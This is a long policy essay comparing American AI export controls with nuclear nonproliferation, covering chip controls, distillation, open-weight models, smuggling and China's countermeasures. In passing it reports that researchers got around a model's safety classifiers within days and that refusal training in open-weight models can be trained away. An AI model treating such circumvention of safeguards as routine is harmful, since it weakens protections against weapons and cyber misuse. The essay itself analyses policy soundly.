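It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Philip Hanson, author of the standard study of Soviet acquisition of Western technology, who thought the embargo "probably" did slow Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Shortly afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy, which could not make good use of the Western technology it did obtain. China's economy is far better at using foreign technology.

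CoCom also strained the alliances it depended on. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline, and their governments told them to carry on. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators traced the improvement to milling machines that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold against the rules. Both disputes were about technology reaching the Soviet Union. The allies who protested in June 2026 objected to losing the models themselves, so their dispute was closer to the one between West Germany and the United States over the bomb.

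CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is not aimed at any particular country. It has 42 members, including Russia, and each decides for itself what to sell. This is one reason Washington now restricts exports alone or in small groups, as it did with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking machines.

### Does AI help the weak or the strong?

Gavin argues that officials pursued nonproliferation because a few warheads let a weak state deter a strong one, so the strongest state has the most to lose when they spread. If AI doesn't have this effect, a dominant state has different reasons for restricting it, and the nuclear comparison may mislead even where the policies look alike.

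There is a good case that frontier AI helps the strong. A hundredth warhead adds little to a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities, but additional chips remain useful because they can train larger models and run more copies of them to design weapons, write software or find security holes in networks. Chips are also very unevenly distributed. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on sales to China, cites estimates that China made about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. American companies' output that year had the computing power of about 18 million of the better Ascend model, more than twenty times as much. That advantage might decide a great deal, even though a twentyfold advantage in warheads has not freed the United States from North Korean deterrence.

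That gap produces a smaller gap in model quality, since a developer who spends twice as much on training gets a model that is less than twice as good. The advantage also lasts only while the leader stays ahead. Both points limit how much the strong gain, but they don't make AI favor the weak.

The opposing argument is that AI resembles the bomb in giving the weak a way to hurt the strong, and that even an older, cheaper model can do this. When it issued the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on American intelligence officials' assessment that AI could support powerful cyberattacks and "lower the barriers to entry" for non-experts seeking weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar conclusion about both states and non-state groups. The bureau gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which might provide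 laboratory instructions and troubleshooting help to people who could not otherwise have made such a weapon. For that, a small group needs only one capable model without safeguards, not a hundred thousand chips. On this view, AI may be worse than the bomb, because a model is a file that can easily be copied, unlike uranium.

A weapon that can hurt a strong state may not deter it. A half-percent chance of nuclear retaliation was enough to deter the imaginary government that would accept 10,000 deaths to conquer its neighbour. But if the neighbour's best weapon were a cyberattack on hospitals and power stations that would kill 3,000 people, the government would invade even if it were certain to be attacked. Cyber weapons are also hard to use as threats, because a state that reveals what it can break into gives its enemy a chance to fix the vulnerability. A biological weapon could kill as many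 people as a nuclear bomb, but it might spread to the country that released it. Cheap AI therefore seems more likely to give small states and terrorists new ways of doing damage than to give them a deterrent that would let them defy Washington.

A dominant state has different interests under these two possibilities. If AI mainly helps the strong, the United States has little to fear from a Malaysian or Portuguese model. It gains by slowing the one rival with comparable resources and selling to everyone else, which is roughly what it has done since November. It would have reason to hold back an ally only if that ally might become a competitor. Self-interest then explains AI restrictions more simply than it explained nuclear ones, because the state would be trying to widen its advantage, whereas nuclear inhibition was meant to stop others from cancelling one. The restrictions would also be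 harder to describe as a service to the world.

If AI mainly helps the weak, nearly every government, including China's, shares the American interest in restricting it. The restrictions would have to reach terrorists, criminals and careless companies, at home as well as abroad, and nationality would be a poor guide to who was dangerous. They would resemble the guarding of fissile material more than any of the four American measures.

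Having the most chips may be an advantage with the newest models even as last year's models become cheap enough for almost anyone. In that case, a single policy is poorly suited to both slowing China and guarding against small groups. Controls on large clusters of chips protect a lead at the frontier but do little about a small group with an old model, and safeguards against such a group do nothing to slow China.

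### What strategists want Washington to do

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this division in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to deter one another, because a state that sought a decisive lead in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They reserve the word "nonproliferation" for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, guard the weights of powerful models, and require safeguards on models the public can use.

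The strategy's nonproliferation is narrower than Gavin's inhibition, since it doesn't treat a capable state's possession of AI as the problem. It still has a nuclear parallel in the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep the bomb from third countries, which Gavin relies on heavily to argue that inhibition was a separate mission. By the same reasoning, an American agreement with China to keep dangerous models from smaller actors would be the best evidence of inhibition in AI, but none of the four measures includes China as a partner. The strategy also leaves open what to do about friendly, middling states such as Brazil or Poland, which are neither superpowers nor rogues, as is true of most countries.

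Sam Winter-Levy surveyed the arguments about those countries for the Carnegie Endowment, after dozens of interviews in the months around the 2024 election, and found three approaches. Supporters of "control" would keep the best chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of allies. Supporters of "diffusion" would sell American technology as widely and quickly as possible, and supporters of "leverage" would sell it in return for concessions.

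The supporters of control came closest to inhibition. Many worked in national security and expected dramatic advances in AI within a few years. They feared that a Gulf government might steal weights from a data centre on its soil or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 memo was influential in Washington, asked whether Americans wanted the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project under "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". Some also worried about safety. Two countries racing to build powerful AI already have reason to skip tests, and a third or fourth competitor would make it harder for any of them to slow down. This concern is not selfish, and it resembles the fear of a world with fifteen or twenty nuclear states.

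The diffusion camp included much of the technology industry, investors such as Marc Andreessen, and people who expected AI to change the world over decades. They argued that refusing to sell would drive buyers to China, and that American controls on commercial satellites had helped foreign rivals grow. They also thought countries that adopted American AI would absorb some American values. Leverage appealed to those who wanted international safety standards and to diplomats courting undecided states.

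Containment is missing from this list because all three camps more or less took the controls on China for granted and argued about everyone else. The Diffusion Rule came out shortly afterwards and borrowed from all three, which may be why so many people disliked it. It capped sales to the middle tier, allowed unrestricted sales to the top tier, and doubled the cap for governments that signed an agreement.

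Other writers thought that even the controls on China were far too weak. Hochberg and Gomez (2024), in *AI is for Allies*, compared AI models to nuclear weapons in the 1950s. They wanted only close allies to receive exports of models trained in the previous five years or AI hardware on the market for less than ten. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would get neither, and would also be denied remote access. A country that resold chips to them would lose its own supply. Neutrality, they wrote, "needs to be taken off the table". They dismissed the idea of making China dependent on American cloud computing, noting that Atoms for Peace had reached around thirty countries, many of them mainly interested in weapons.

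Hochberg and Gomez's nuclear comparison conflicts with their title. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States did not think the bomb was for allies, and it used much of its influence to keep it from them. Hochberg and Gomez propose CoCom with harsher penalties. American Compass would also prohibit all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It would prefer allied cooperation, but if that fell short, it would have Washington use its authority over foreign products that contain American technology, starting with the least intrusive measures. It rejects Lutnick's hope that China will become addicted to American technology, arguing that in solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications, Western companies entered the Chinese market, lost their technology and then lost the industry.

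Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen question how much China's progress in AI matters. Their CSIS essay, *AI and Grand Strategy*, applies to AI the foreign-policy school of restraint, which holds that the United States can do much less abroad because geography and nuclear deterrence keep it safe. On this view, a rival's gains in AI matter only if they threaten the American homeland. Lonergan and Jensen write that there will be several centres of AI power and that "in this sense, perhaps, AI is similar to nuclear weaponry". They argue that Washington should invest at home, welcome European efforts at autonomy and use trade restrictions sparingly. China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earths, and it has already shown that it can restrict exports too.

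This is close to Kenneth Waltz's view that once a state can deter attack with nuclear weapons, it need not care much how strong others become. American presidents never accepted that argument for nuclear weapons, and they show little sign of accepting it for AI. The argument also depends on AI leaving nuclear deterrence intact. If a much better AI could find submarines at sea or disable the systems that launch missiles, a Chinese lead in AI would directly threaten the American homeland, and Lonergan and Jensen's own standard would justify trying to prevent it. They don't examine that possibility. Nuclear deterrence also offers little protection against a terrorist group that has a biological weapon and no territory to retaliate against.

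## Can frontier AI be held back as the bomb was?

Whether Washington can keep frontier AI from others does not depend on why it wants to. Several industry leaders think the nuclear precedent is useful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the IAEA as an example for governing AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on that scale. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them, and that AI has no such ingredient. It adds that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and that AI's value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position.

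### Chips and uranium

The essay overstates how much the ingredients of nuclear weapons and AI differ. It describes the nuclear ones as finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore is fairly common, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all mined their own. The scarce ingredient was a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Advanced chips are scarce in much the same way, since they come from a few factories that rely on a few suppliers. They may be easier to control, because Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Brazil all built centrifuge plants against American wishes, while ASML is still the only company selling the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips.

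China is short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, despite signs of large-scale smuggling.

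But a shortage of chips hinders an AI developer less than a shortage of uranium hinders a bomb program. A government with a fifth of the material it needs for a bomb can't build one, while a developer with a fifth of its rival's chips can train the same model in five times as long, or a smaller one in the same time, and either will be useful. It can also learn to use its chips more efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), say American developers rely on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese developers take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance.

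### What an inspector could see

A large AI project is easier to find than a small enrichment plant but harder to interpret. A centrifuge plant that can make one bomb's worth of uranium a year can run on a few hundred kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Iran built its Natanz and Fordow plants in secret, and they became public only in 2002 and 2009. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and satellites can see its buildings and power lines.

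Inspectors who find an undeclared centrifuge plant have good evidence of wrongdoing. They can also wipe surfaces in a declared plant and find particles of uranium enriched beyond the permitted level. Finding a data centre shows only that someone is using computers, because the same chips can answer customers' questions by day and train a new model at night. Training also leaves no residue, and other countries often learn of a new model when its developer announces it.

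Nuclear weapons also have a customary threshold, the first test, which earthquake sensors around the world can detect. Israel's case shows that the line is blurrier than AI Frontiers suggests, but India's 1974 test still gave other governments something definite to respond to. AI has no comparable event. The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations measured the computation used to train a model rather than what the model could do, and a developer could stop just short of it.

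AI models gain abilities gradually, as their rate of success rises. For example, Britain's AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Chinese models on *The Last Ones*, a 32-step simulated network attack that AISI devised. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, got to step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, averaged step 17 and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven times in ten. Nobody could name the day on which Chinese models became able to attack a network on their own, so there was no obvious day to impose a penalty.

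### Copies and civilian uses

Each bomb needs its own fissile material, but a developer has to train a model only once. The weights of Llama 3.1, at 810 gigabytes, could be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in about eleven minutes. Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuge designs were easy to copy too, but Pakistan then needed years to build and run the machines. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, though they still need chips to run it. The eleven H100s that Llama requires cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang could afford.

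Most countries also gave up fairly little under nonproliferation, because they could buy reactor fuel abroad and have nuclear power without the means to make a bomb. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy anyway. AI has no obvious equivalent of reactor fuel, because the knowledge that lets a model attack a network also lets it repair one. Fable 5's classifiers were an attempt to create such an equivalent, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them within three days.

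A government that withholds a frontier model deprives other countries of its medical, commercial and scientific uses, and its developer of sales. This also creates a market for substitutes, as the American nuclear fuel shortage of 1974 did for Urenco.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the subtler of two ways in which AI abilities spread despite restrictions. The developer starts with its own model, the "student", which must already handle language reasonably well. It sends thousands of questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest word by word, as in ordinary training. The advantage is better training text, because the teacher can write careful solutions to hard problems on request, and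 few web pages contain them.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reproduces a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. One of the papers, from 2024, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to improve an Alibaba model. That is a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of words used in ordinary training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

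Chip controls do not prevent distillation, because only answers available to any customer cross the border. Distillation is also legal and common. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, with some exceptions, but those contracts are hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides its identity.

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work, and say the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted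 for training its V3 model is misleading because it omits the cost of this data.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, more than six months after V3 and R1. The claim about these two American models can only be right for later updates to DeepSeek's models.

The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was switched off for eighteen days, so Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. That is enough time to refine a model but not to build one. Even so, if the agencies are right, a Chinese company used a model that Washington had closed to all foreigners a few weeks earlier.

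Observers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also point to efficiency.

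The agencies' figures show how much the companies copied, not how much the copying helped them. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and developers still need chips to build the student model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation too heavily would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation therefore better explains how a company stays close behind the leader than how it gets ahead. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 led at least one global ranking for long coding tasks, which would be hard to do by copying alone.

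The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers would be risky, because an honest customer whose heavy use looked suspicious would receive worse answers without knowing it.

### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights is a much simpler way for the technology to spread, and it is usually deliberate. Nuclear suppliers do nothing comparable. The equivalent would be a state offering finished warheads to anyone who asked, which Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear powers from doing.

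According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread to private computers and the developer can no longer monitor misuse, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps only a little, since someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. The safeguards on the recent open models barely hindered AISI's testers.

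The institute compared open models with earlier American models of similar ability. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence, it matched a model almost seven months older. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper, with a full attempt at a simulated attack costing about $85 with Anthropic's model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

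TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3 as well, under its own licence. Kimi K3 is still well behind the leading American models at the most dangerous work. In 41 tests on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. But anyone with enough chips can now run it, and the release can't be undone.

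Washington cannot do much about this through export controls, because the companies publishing the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. An order like the one in June can therefore deny a bank in Toronto only about the last four months of progress, and it gives the bank a reason to try a Chinese model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

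### How fast does a given ability get cheap?

The bomb became easier to make, but slowly. Roughly three decades passed between the first gaseous diffusion plants and the commercial use of centrifuges, which need far less electricity. AI gets cheaper much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

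Suppose that a rich state can spend a hundred times as much on using AI as a poor one. The poor state can afford the same score once the cost has fallen a hundredfold, after *t* years:

13^*t* = 100

*t* = log 100 ÷ log 13 = 2 ÷ 1.114 ≈ 1.8 years

Actual costs can fall even more sharply. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at an average of 30 cents a question. At that price, a hundred million questions would have cost $30 million. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, so the same number would have cost $40,000.

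The 13-fold rate is an average. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The poor state would wait about 1.1 years at the faster rate and about 3 years at the slower one. If the rate declines steadily from one to the other, the wait for a newly reached score is about 1.4 years.

The calculation has two large gaps. First, it concerns a fixed score, and by the time the poor state reaches it, the rich one will have better models. That matters a great deal to a state that wants to match the American military, but little to a terrorist group, for which last year's model may be enough. Second, it includes the cost of using a model but not of training one. GPT-5.6 Luna belongs to an American company, so a state that Washington had cut off could not buy it. That state would have to train its own model or wait for someone to publish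 one as good.

Economists also disagree about how fast prices are falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 3,208 models, adjusts for quality, and finds that prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take more than six years. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and use more tokens. Zhu follows prices across the market, whereas Epoch looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score. A government with little money would also look for the cheapest way, so Epoch's method probably suits this question better, but only for abilities as well defined as passing an exam.

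Falling prices could also help the United States. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability. A foreign company that can buy a cheap American model has less reason to download a Chinese one, though this works only where Washington allows the sale.

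### How far behind China is

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested so far, to be about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. The tests DeepSeek itself chose suggested a lag of only two months.

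The two results differ because they come from different tests. On a 2024 mathematics competition whose questions are public, DeepSeek's model scored 96 percent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers work on improving their scores on widely quoted tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found a smaller gap on public tests (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten months). CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, which might raise suspicions of bias, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch's average is close to CAISI's figure.

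Other estimates make the gap look almost negligible. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gave a figure of about 3 percent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for every leading model.

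The lag may not keep shrinking. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility in late November of a gap of up to nine months, and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

It is also hard to say how much of the present lag the chip controls caused, because American developers were ahead before the controls began in October 2022. If the twentyfold American advantage in chip output gives a lead of seven or eight months, that lead is real but short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and France took more than fourteen.

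### What a few months are worth

AI Frontiers accepts that export controls delay rivals, and asks how the controlling country will use the time. Supporters can answer that delay is enough if the leader uses it well. The nuclear record supports them up to a point. Slowing a programme by years gave governments time to change their minds. West Germany elected a chancellor who wanted to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Africa decided it no longer needed its bombs. Seven months is seldom long enough for that, so in AI the benefit has to come from how the leader uses its lead.

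The argument is strongest for computer security. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, though many customers take longer to install the fix. By the same reasoning, the June order had a drawback, because it kept foreign defenders from the newest models for eighteen days, about 15 percent of a four-month lead, while Chinese developers went on working.

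A lead over China matters less if the armed forces take years to adopt new software, as they often do. It would matter far more if AI sped up AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead each month. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Public models show no such runaway lead so far, because the average gap in 2026 is about what it has been since 2023.

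For technology that is already widespread, AI Frontiers recommends national and international standards, citing the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Standards suit companies that want to sell their products openly, but they do little to stop someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards, the case that most worries people who fear biological weapons. AI Frontiers says it is still uncertain whether that danger is real. If it is, a few months' delay would help much less than it does against hackers. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine, which was developed unusually fast, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and open models are only about four months behind the frontier.

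## How are other states resisting AI restrictions?

Governments that faced American nuclear restrictions built their own technology, pooled their efforts, bargained for exemptions or evaded the rules. Governments are now responding to AI restrictions in the same four ways. China is building its own technology and evading the rules on a larger scale than any government did in the nuclear case, and it can also retaliate. Most of Washington's partners are bargaining. Pooling has so far produced some shared supercomputers, but much of it is still at the planning stage.

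### China's own chips

China began trying to make its own chips before the United States imposed controls on AI. The government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. The fund's third phase, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

China's spending has not solved its chip manufacturing problem. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use machines that print with deep ultraviolet light. Its wavelength is about 14 times that of the extreme ultraviolet light used in the machines ASML is barred from selling to China. To draw lines finer than deep ultraviolet light can print in one pass, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The extra passes slow production, and small misalignments between them reduce the number of working chips on each silicon wafer. Reuters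 reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It produced the light but had not yet made a working chip, and the people Reuters interviewed thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Even the 800,000 that American Compass cites would match only about 650,000 Nvidia H100s, assuming all were 910Cs, the better model.

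Not all of this output was domestic. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found a silicon die made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the dies on Huawei's behalf. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way, enough for about a million Ascend 910C processors.

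Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, and the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that it outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period by about two-thirds. It also uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. China has plenty of power and can tolerate this, but the approach requires more of the chips that SMIC struggles to make.

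Huawei's plans, published in September 2025, imply that it will stay behind Nvidia for years. Huawei expects its best chip of late 2028 to have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 32,000. Nvidia's B200, which began shipping around the end of 2024, has about 36,000.

### Rare earths and the refusal to buy

China's most effective response has been to restrict its own exports. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and factory machines. In April 2025, in response to President Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. The following month, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

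In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This rule closely imitated the American claim of authority over foreign chips made with American technology. Three weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a recent rule that extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

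Retaliation had therefore removed an American control, but it is less clear that it also won China better chips. Trump approved H200 sales about six weeks after the meeting, but he also had Nvidia's lobbying and a 25 percent share of the revenue to consider.

China has discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Washington allows. In July 2025, two weeks after the administration said it would license the H20 again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The regulator cited American proposals for location tracking, which were meant to stop smuggling but gave China an argument against buying the chips. In September the regulator reportedly told large internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, and in November Reuters reported that data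 centres with state funding had to use domestic chips.

The refusal makes sense as industrial policy. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software, and Huawei cannot improve that software without customers. But after holding up the H200 at customs in January 2026, China reportedly approved purchases by a few large companies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), American records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, though not all of them have necessarily been delivered.

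### Smuggling and rented chips

Diversion, in which controlled goods reach a banned user through a permitted one, is an old way around export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from court cases, resellers' advertisements and rumors. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a network handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and its workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

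The largest known inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) includes a report that puts Megaspeed's Nvidia deals at $13 billion. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Singapore's police and customs began their own in February 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over. Washington did not put Megaspeed and six affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist until November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

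EconoTimes reports that House Democrats have asked whether someone halted the inquiry. But a criminal investigation can also be a good reason to delay a public blacklisting, and the Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. Politics still affected policy. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the November chip rule as the work of a department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

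In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November (NPR, November 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, December 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). American officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Huang had a relationship, of spying for China. Huang disputes this, and Singapore's police did not investigate the executive for espionage (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence that it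 had not.

In 2025 Singapore accounted for a widely quoted 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but companies there used only 1 percent of its chips. This gap is weaker evidence of diversion than it looks, because most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. Buyers order them through Singapore offices and have them sent elsewhere, which is ordinary business for a trading centre but also makes a diverted shipment harder to notice.

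Until November, Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips because they could rent them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites a forecast that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That capacity could hold about 450,000 H100 chips, whereas the November rule allows 758 in a data centre without a licence. ByteDance may still keep some of the capacity, because the rule exempts recommendation systems and TikTok depends on one.

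### Allies who were asked to join in

The Diffusion Rule drew objections from governments it put in the middle tier. On the day the Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, two European Commissioners publicly expressed concern about its limits on some EU countries and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland raised the matter with the Commission. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so", since they had supported American security policy more vigorously than some countries in the top tier.

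The caps would also have become tighter relative to the frontier every year, because a country's allowance of computing power would have stayed the same while data centres elsewhere kept growing. CSIS calculated that an allowance of about 50,000 H100s equalled 21,987 B200s or 13,192 of the chip after that. A common defence of the rule was that few middle-tier countries were serious competitors in AI anyway, but CSIS answers that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

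Since the administration never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether these governments would have done more than complain. The Netherlands and Japan had to decide whether to comply, because Washington wanted them to restrict their own companies. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Dutch government did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September.

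Washington then asked for more, including an end to the maintenance of machines already in China. This was expensive for ASML, which made more than a third of its sales there in 2024. In Japan, Bloomberg reported, Toyota had warned officials that China might respond to new controls by cutting off minerals needed for cars. Both governments gave way in part. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of two older ASML models from Washington, which had been controlling them directly. The machines stayed restricted. That December Washington exempted both countries from parts of its new rules.

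### The five countries named in November

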